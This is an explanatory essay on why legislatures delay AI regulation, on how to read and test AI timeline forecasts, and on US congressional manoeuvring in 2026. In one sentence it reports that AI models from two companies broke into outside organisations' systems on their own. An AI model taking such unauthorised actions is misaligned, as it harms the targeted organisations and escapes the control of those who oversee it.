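# Why policymakers delay on emerging technologies, and how reliable AI timeline predictions have been

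## The decision legislators face and the terms it needs

Legislatures often have to decide whether to regulate a technology before anyone knows what it will do or when. They now face that decision with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build general-purpose AI, which is software that can do many kinds of work, from summarising documents to writing computer programs. Some of the people who build it expect it to outdo humans at most intellectual work within a few years, while others expect its large effects to take decades.

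*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes lawmakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Legislatures may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

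A popular response to the dilemma is that lawmakers should wait until the capability is certain, because past predictions about this technology have failed.

A writer in Reason (2023), a libertarian American magazine, reviewed a series of failed prophecies and concluded that fears about AI deserve "a grain of salt". In August 2025 David Sacks, an adviser on AI to President Trump, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", as Fortune (2025) reported. He meant stories in which one leading model sets off a sudden "takeoff" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability in every area. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden opened with the Mayan calendar and recommended that AI companies regulate themselves. He was writing in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were asking for rules that Congress, according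 to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), was in no hurry to write.

The list of failed predictions in Reason includes nuclear war, famine, vanishing species and the end of oil, and Hyden's adds climate change. None of these predictions is about AI, so a legislator may learn something from them about alarm in general, but rather little about AI.

Even a complete list of failed AI forecasts would not show that legislators should wait for certainty before acting. Unreliable forecasts can be too late as well as too early, and the argument for waiting ignores the harm that waiting could do. Nobody can be certain of a capability until someone has built and tested the system, so a legislature that strictly follows this rule starts drafting after the capability exists. Some officials ask only for evidence, which can come sooner. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes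 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on the ground that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

### Capability, deployment and effect

People who disagree about whether a prediction failed are often talking about different events. A capability is something a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment is the widespread use of a capability in ordinary work or life. The effect on society is what changes as a result, such as how much people produce or who has a job.

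Software development shows how far apart these can be. On capability, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Deployment followed quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that 16.46 million public "commits", or saved bundles of changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub were credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times the count a year before. This count measures activity and doesn't show how much usable software was produced.

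In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when AI use was less widespread. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects and finished 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

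Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still do the later steps. Someone has to review the code and decide whether it is ready to release, so extra code adds little to output if that person works no faster than before. The study does not cover software that companies write for internal use, which never reaches a marketplace. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to ease some of these bottlenecks, so the 30% figure reflects the tools and working habits of the study period and may not last.

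The prediction that "AI will transform programming" had come true by the commit figures, but not by the use of new apps, when the study ended. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on how technologies spread, assigns a different measure to each stage: benchmarks (standard tests) for the underlying methods, controlled studies for how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final adaptation. Narayanan cites the news that AI can pass the bar exam as an example of confusing these measures, since lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

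The right stage for legislators to act depends on the harm. Large job losses require wide deployment, which gives some warning, but a break-in to a computer network requires only one capable system, used once. If legislators wait for economic indicators before acting on harms like the break-in, the law will come too late, even if the indicators are sound.

### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Newspapers tend to print it as a year. A careful forecaster holds something more like a table, with probability spread over many dates. Take an imaginary forecaster who gives these figures for the first AI system able to keep a company's accounts with no human help:

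| Year of arrival | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 32% |
| 2029 | 15% | 47% |
| 2030 | 11% | 58% |
| 2031 | 8% | 66% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 14% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | |

The modal year is the most likely year. The largest figure for any one year in the middle column is 22%, for 2028, so the mode is 2028. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The right-hand column passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. The mode is earlier than the median because much of the probability is in a long tail of late dates.

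The headline "Expert predicts AI accountants in 2028" would correctly name the year the expert considers most likely, but it would still mislead, because the expert also sees a 68% chance that no such system will exist at the end of 2028.

If 2028 ends without one and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the first two rows drop out and 68 percentage points remain. Half of 68 is 34, and the rows for 2029, 2030 and 2031 add up to 34 (15 + 11 + 8), so the new median is the end of 2031. The median is now more than a year later, though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Sometimes forecasters do just postpone a prediction that failed, and a reader who has only the headline year cannot tell which has happened.

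The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a widely read scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. When the group later updated its forecasts, several newspapers reported a large delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that the newspapers had compared its old modal year with a new median. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had a median for AGI of 2028 when the scenario came out and of December 2030 by January 2026. His median moved back by more than two years, but by less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. When Sacks gave his verdict in August 2025, a forecast centred on 2028 or later could look less likely than before, but it could not yet have failed because its date had not come.

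Legislators need not plan around the median forecast date. One reader of *broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with much of it but argues that most people should still focus on early dates, because early arrival is more dangerous and present effort does more good in that case. This advice is for individuals deciding where to put their effort, and a legislature has more reason to consider the harm of being wrong because its decisions bind everyone. Legislators can still consider how much depends on a date separately from how likely it is.

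### Judging a forecaster by the record

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen.

A base rate is how often similar forecasts came true in the past. If 15 out of 100 similar forecasts came true on time, 15% is a sensible starting point for the next one, before anyone looks at its merits.

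Reason quotes a failed prophecy from the philosopher Bertrand Russell that is a good test of both calibration and base rates. In 1963 Russell put the odds at "about three to one against survival" for the human race to the end of the century. That leaves a 25% chance of survival, and events with a 25% chance happen often. One outcome is very weak evidence about Russell's calibration. A long run of such forecasts would be better evidence, and forecasters grade them with measures such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between probability and outcome. Russell's forecast is also an unusual entry in a base rate, because nobody would have been left to record it if it had come true.

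Some sceptics reject forecasting altogether. In a passage from *AI Snake Oil* quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write of the risk from AGI that "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, this undercuts the argument for waiting as much as the alarm, because the argument for waiting relies on a record of failed predictions, which is past data. A legislator cannot consistently dismiss history as a guide and also cite it as evidence that forecasters are unreliable. But their remark is about the risk from AGI, and past data do exist for narrower claims, such as the date by which AI will pass a named test.

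### Who publishes timelines

A timeline promoter is a person or organisation that publicly argues for a near date and asks for action, money or attention because of it. The term does not imply bad faith or error.

People who promote near dates for AI have different motives. The head of an AI company may believe in a near date and also profit from it, since it attracts investors and staff. Legislators have noticed the commercial motive. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Knott is suspicious of "people in big business who want to leverage big government" against their smaller competitors. His suspicion is reasonable up to a point, although the rules in question would bind the large companies too. Independent forecasters have no product to protect and depend on a reputation for accuracy, but they also need readers, and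 more people will read about a vivid near date than a wide spread of probability. Campaigners need urgency to move donors and politicians, and have little to gain from saying there is plenty of time.

People who promote long timelines have interests as well. A company that wants to avoid new rules benefits if the danger seems remote. In CBS News's *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic." He advises a president who opposes new restrictions on American AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", in slides drawn from a paper and book project built on that thesis. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to check forecasts against outcomes, whether the forecasts are comforting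 or frightening.

### Four outcomes

The legislature can act now or wait, and the capability can arrive soon or not. "Soon" means within the time the legislature would need to pass a law and bring it into force. Something can go wrong in each of these four cases.

| | The capability arrives soon | The capability does not arrive soon |
|---|---|---|
| **The legislature acts** | A law is in force, but its drafters had never seen the system it governs. It may regulate the wrong thing while the public assumes that the problem is in hand. | Companies pay to comply with rules against an absent danger. The rules may outlast their purpose, and the next warning meets a colder reception. |
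| **The legislature waits** | Harm can begin before any rule applies. Lawmakers then draft in a hurry, and no later law can undo some kinds of damage. | Nothing visibly goes wrong. Lawmakers may mistake luck for judgement, and may reach the next decision no better prepared. |

Supporters of waiting worry about the top right cell. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that today's regulatory mistakes "will harden tomorrow into obstacles to innovation" and argues that policymakers err far more often by rushing than by delaying. That may well be true of technology law in general, but the rarer mistake can still do more harm. Opponents of waiting worry about the bottom left cell. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible".

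The failure of past predictions can make the scenario in the left-hand column less likely, but it does not change the contents of the cells, which legislators have to weigh separately. "Acting" can mean anything from a ban to a duty to report test results, and the lighter measures have smaller downsides if the capability does not arrive.

Anyone filling in the table should also use a current picture of the technology. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical theorems that had gone unproved for decades. According to Prior, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models broke into outside organisations' systems on their own.

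## Working out why a legislature is waiting

A legislator who blames failed forecasts for a delay may be sincere, but may also have an election in seven weeks, a committee chair who will not schedule a vote and no adviser who understands the technology. Better forecasts would not solve any of those problems, so anyone who wants to judge the delay has to find out what is causing it.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

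The best-known explanation of why technology is hard to regulate is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can steer a technology most easily early on, before anyone knows what its effects will be. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote. By the time the need is obvious, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it, so change has become slow and expensive.

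*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are and which activities cause them. Control means having the technical skill, legal authority and political support to do something about them. As a technology spreads, knowledge tends to grow but control tends to shrink.

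In practice, governments have done better than the dilemma suggests. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its radiation is projected to cause no deaths, even though Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest example of the dilemma. Regulators knew little about how a rare accident would unfold, but they could control the technology well because there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Regulators had less control over car exhaust because they started late, with millions of dirty cars already on the road, but chemists understood the pollutants and the rules caught up. According to the article, catching up late works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

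General-purpose AI has fewer of these advantages. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and AI fits that description well. AI does share one advantage with nuclear power, at least for now. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a legislature knows whom to regulate.

The "pacing problem" is the related idea that technology changes faster than the law. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the technology analyst Larry Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Gary Marchant, a law professor, developed the idea in a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He argued that many laws assume existing technology will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become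 slower to adjust.

Critics object that both ideas treat technology as if it develops by itself, when people decide what to fund and build and when to release it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading AI companies to slow down, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). His appeal makes sense only if people can control the pace.

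The speed of lawmaking varies too. ABC News recalled that Congress and the White House moved fast in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2008 the Treasury asked for a bank rescue on 20 September, and the bill became law on 3 October. When a legislature that can act in two weeks takes years over another subject, there is usually a more specific reason than general slowness.

### What slows a legislature down

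**Missing evidence.** Sometimes legislators lack the facts they need, and waiting can be worthwhile if those facts will arrive in time. But uncertainty can favor people who profit from the activity in question. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that fleets overfish even where laws are meant to prevent it, because nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can withstand and the people who profit from fishing press for the most optimistic estimate. An AI company with a release date has a similar interest in interpreting an unclear safety test favorably.

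**Voters.** Politicians may get little credit for preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief but gained none for preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Relief is money that people receive and notice, so the result may not carry over fully to AI rules, which pay nobody. Still, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the 2026 elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. That fits the pattern, because voters already see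 those costs on their bills.

**Veto points and the calendar.** A veto point is a stage at which one person or group can stop a bill. In the United States, a bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and it usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. It then needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Elections take weeks out of this process because members go home to campaign. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. The House therefore had finished drafts to consider, but most bills in Congress die whatever their subject, so the count doesn't show a special reluctance about AI.

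**A legislature may be waiting because it has too few technical staff.** Congress used to have its own experts on new technology at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting spending. The office had about 140 permanent staff and published some 750 studies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken on part of the work. In March 2023, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told a House committee that the government lacked the expertise to manage the changes AI was bringing, as Hickok and Rotenberg recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026).

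It is harder to show that better staffing would speed up legislation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that formal technology assessment has rarely guided decisions about risk in advance, and has more often moved on to easier questions or turned into paperwork. Expert staff may help a legislature write a better law without making it more willing to pass one.

**Lobbying and campaign money.** In 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment on 191 congressional offices. A political group asked each office for a meeting and told a randomly chosen subset that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew this. The experiment shows that money buys access, but not that it buys delay.

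In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign organisation with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. But the industry is not united in its lobbying. A year later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those asking for oversight, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

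**Fear of falling behind.** Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. This argument against stopping has much less force against a duty to report accidents, which would hardly slow anyone down. Two weeks later President Trump said the country was "leading by a lot". If he was right, the United States could accept some delay and stay ahead, though a legislator might reply that the country leads because nobody has slowed development.

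**Federal and state power.** Two sides can both sincerely want a federal AI law and still block each other's bills because they disagree about overriding state laws. Many American states have written AI laws, and Congress can override, or "preempt", them with a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would do this for three years. Republicans such as Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, want federal rules to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

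The remaining cause is the memory of failed forecasts. Several causes usually operate at once, and politicians do not always give their real reasons, so their actions are often better evidence of why they are waiting than their statements.

| Cause of delay | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Lawmakers fund tests, demand data and set a date to look at the results. |
| Voters | Bills about costs that people already feel move ahead of bills about harms that have not happened. |
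| Veto points and the calendar | Supporters talk about the days left and the votes they lack, and hardly mention the technology. |
| Thin technical staff | Members ask companies to propose the rules, or repeat a company's description of its own safeguards. |
| Lobbying and campaign money | A member's position changes after a meeting or a donation, with no new facts. |
| Fear of falling behind | The objection stays the same whether the proposal is a ban or a reporting duty. |
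| Federal and state power | Negotiators agree on the duties and argue about whose law applies. |
| Failed forecasts | A member names the forecast that failed, and gives more weight to forecasters with a better record. |

### Congress in autumn 2026

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the talks said that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was a major reason for them. The talks included two of the people best placed to block a bill, since Thune decided what reached the Senate floor and Cruz ran the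 committee.

The industry then asked for regulation. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei said that AI companies must slow down. Altman agreed the same day and Elon Musk added his support, as Stanciuc recounts in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never in his career seen an industry ask for regulation this way.

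Some Republicans suspected that big business was acting out of self-interest. Representative Brad Knott's complaint, which Prior reported, amounts to a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit, often by making them too costly for smaller rivals. That charge is easier to judge by reading a particular bill than by guessing at a chief executive's motives. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would put its duties on large developers of the most advanced models, so it would do little to hold back small competitors. A licence that every developer had to buy would deserve more suspicion.

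The White House rejected the requests at once. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and said the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. He had also called the issue a "hoax". Johnson said the next day that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-regulate".

Senators mostly gave other reasons. Roll Call reported that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, pointed to the short time left and to other priorities, and that several senators said their party's policy lunch that Tuesday had not covered AI regulation in any depth. Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, listed things Congress had failed to finish, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy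 heck moment," in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

A few senators pushed for AI bills anyway. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) and Roll Call report that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI. Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that the companies would control, which he thought was the only feasible measure. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress takes over.

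Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. That day Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

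According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He also said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill.

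On the same day, Trump had lunch with the heads of the AI companies and promised never to "stifle" the technology. He and the executives signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It added that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation.

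Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, as Giella noted in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity prices rather than dangerous models. Even so, a politician who read the result had less reason to think that voters ignore AI.

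AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a plan for the first day of the new Congress, proposed a select committee on AI, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems on their own. By 20 November Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers, and a joint committee of both chambers.

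The calendar explains much of this delay, but not why Johnson wouldn't promise a bill for later. Trump's opposition probably mattered more, because a Republican majority had little to gain from sending him a bill he did not want. The new Congress, which meets in January, will help show which mattered more. If the main obstacles were the calendar and the old leadership, bills should start to reach the floor in 2027. If the main obstacle was Trump, Congress may pass bills that he then vetoes. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto.

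### Whether legislators distrust the forecasts

Few of the reasons members of Congress gave that autumn concerned the record of AI forecasts. Barrasso talked about time, Scott about the state of Congress, and Cruz about state laws and the powers of a new board. Johnson came closest when he called the fears overstated, but his reason for leaving companies alone was China. David Sacks of the White House made the clearest statement that past predictions had failed, in his August 2025 verdict on the "Doomer narratives".

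Warner said that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He was arguing for his own bill and probably exaggerated, since Roll Call had found two weeks earlier that some members doubted whether Congress needed to act. But if distrust of forecasts were the main cause of delay, members who supported delay should have been easier to find.

Surveys of officials help only a little. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, the second after the release of ChatGPT. Many respondents felt poorly informed about AI, and a majority supported federal oversight. But the surveys covered AI's likely effects and possible policies, and local officials do not vote in Congress. A survey could settle the question by asking legislators and their staff by what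 year they expect a named capability, how confident they are, and whether they would vote differently if the date were five years earlier.

The evidence that distrust of forecasts causes delay is therefore weak. Distrust could still matter in two ways. A politician who dislikes regulation for other reasons may use failed predictions as a convenient argument, and a better forecast would remove that argument without changing the vote. Or the few people who distrust forecasts may have the power to block a bill. For example, a president who thinks the danger is a hoax can hold up a bill that most of Congress would accept.

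### Telling reasoned waiting from drift

Waiting can be a sensible decision. A legislature is more likely to have chosen to wait, rather than drifted into delay, if someone is gathering evidence and someone has said what finding would change the decision.

Johnson's position in September fails on the second question. He said lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate", but he named no result that would lead him to support a bill. The Joint Commitment has the same weakness. The companies promised internal and external reviews, which may produce useful evidence, but nobody said which result would lead lawmakers to write the voluntary steps into law.

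Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, did name a condition for acting. He said the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, to deal with it. That condition is clear, but it can be met only after a catastrophe has happened. Cruz objected because he wanted other terms, which a negotiation can give him without any new evidence about AI.

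Gathering evidence is not enough by itself. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, organised meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg objected at the time that the meetings were off the record, and they still think the Senate made a serious mistake by doing so much of its work on AI in private. In 2024 a bipartisan group that Schumer had formed published a report recommending at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, according to ABC News. The senators had heard plenty of evidence but had not committed to any particular action in response.

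A better answer would be specific. Suppose a senator opposes mandatory testing today but promises to vote for it if government testers find that a model can break into a power company's network without human help. The senator may have chosen the wrong test or set the bar too high, but other people can argue about that, the testers know what to look for, and everyone can see later whether the senator kept the promise.

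## Stating a timeline claim so that it can be checked

A senator who says which test result would win their vote gives other people something to check. Forecasters can do the same with a timeline, but many don't. For example, nobody can show that "AI will soon transform accounting" is false, because the speaker hasn't defined "transform" or given a date.

A claim that people can check later has six parts:

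1. **The event.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that people mean by "timelines", from the first system with a particular ability to the death of every human being. Two people who agree about everything can give dates years apart if they have different events in mind.
2. **The threshold, with its baseline.** The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave this as twice the speed of a year earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave it as twice the company's historical rate. The two agree only if the company was still moving at its historical rate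 a year ago.
3. **The date.** "By 31 December 2029" runs out. "Within two years" starts again whenever somebody repeats it.
4. **The probability.** "Could" and "we expect" cover anything from one chance in four to near certainty, so a forecaster can decide afterwards which they meant.
5. **The conditions.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that they had not made clear whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their notes implied that they did, but some of them had assumed the opposite. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed legal speed limits on AI development. If Congress passed them, a late arrival would be weak evidence against anyone who had assumed no limits.
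6. **The judge.** Someone has to decide whether the event happened, and they need access to the evidence.

The imaginary forecaster who gave AI accountants a 47% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 could restate the claim as follows: "If no law forbids the trial, there is a 47% chance that by 31 December 2029 an AI system will have kept the accounts of 50 companies for a full year, without human help and with no more errors than the companies' accountants made before. A named auditing body will use the companies' records to judge whether this has happened."

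People already disagree about who should judge. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI to be a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that METR read a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

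In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted findings, thought the company had already met it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

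### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In a post about them, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The sentence has an event and a rough date, but no probability, conditions or judge. That autumn a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to turn it into a claim that could fail, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

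The event came with a description. By "powerful AI", Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research inferred that such a system could do three kinds of work:

- all or virtually all AI research and development, at least about as fast as human researchers would do it;
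- virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely at any one company, in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

On this reading, the prediction is clearly false if AI plainly can do none of the three by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since Redwood's researcher took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year. The prediction is correct only if AI can do all three, because they all follow from Amodei's description. AI might also take over AI research by June and still be unable to do most office jobs, and anyone checking the prediction should decide now how to count that result. Redwood's researcher treated automated AI research as the minimum, and as the easiest part to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

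Redwood Research had to guess what probability Anthropic meant. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in the document it actually submitted, Anthropic wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, while its own researcher's estimate was 6%.

The researcher also worked backwards from the prediction to earlier milestones, so that people could start checking it before July 2027. If powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027, AI should have made research engineers about five times faster by September 2026 and taken over virtually all of their work by December. The researcher expected engineers to be only about 1.75 times faster by the end of 2026.

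As of early December 2026, the prediction is still open. AI has met one part of Amodei's description by proving unsolved theorems, but even forecasters with very short timelines say the full automation of AI research is yet to come.

The evidence now supports Anthropic more than it did, though. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He is an interested party, but METR's findings also suggest faster progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate from them that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood Research's rough conversion, that corresponds to engineers working ten times faster, which is far beyond what its researcher had forecast for 2026. The 1.7 figure is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

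In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research also concedes a forecasting error. The researcher had expected AI to complete jobs about four times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's standard tasks, but the actual gap was about 20 times.

Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean the point when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, which is close to the first of Redwood's three tests. One of their methods gives February 2027, but most give July 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A miss therefore still looks more likely than not, but 6% now looks too low.

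Amodei has since made two new forecasts. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called it likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer". These forecasts run to the middle of 2028. Even if one of them comes true, the March 2025 forecast will still have been wrong.

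### Headlines and question wording

Forecasters who consider a range of dates plausible can still become known for a single year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. A scenario has to give each event a single date, even if its writers are unsure when the event will happen. Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, had a median forecast of 2030 for that milestone.

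The group wrote that they were "depicting one of many possible futures", but they also gave their goal as "predictive accuracy" and put a single year in the title. They were therefore partly responsible when people read their work as a firm prediction. They added a note about the modal year only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

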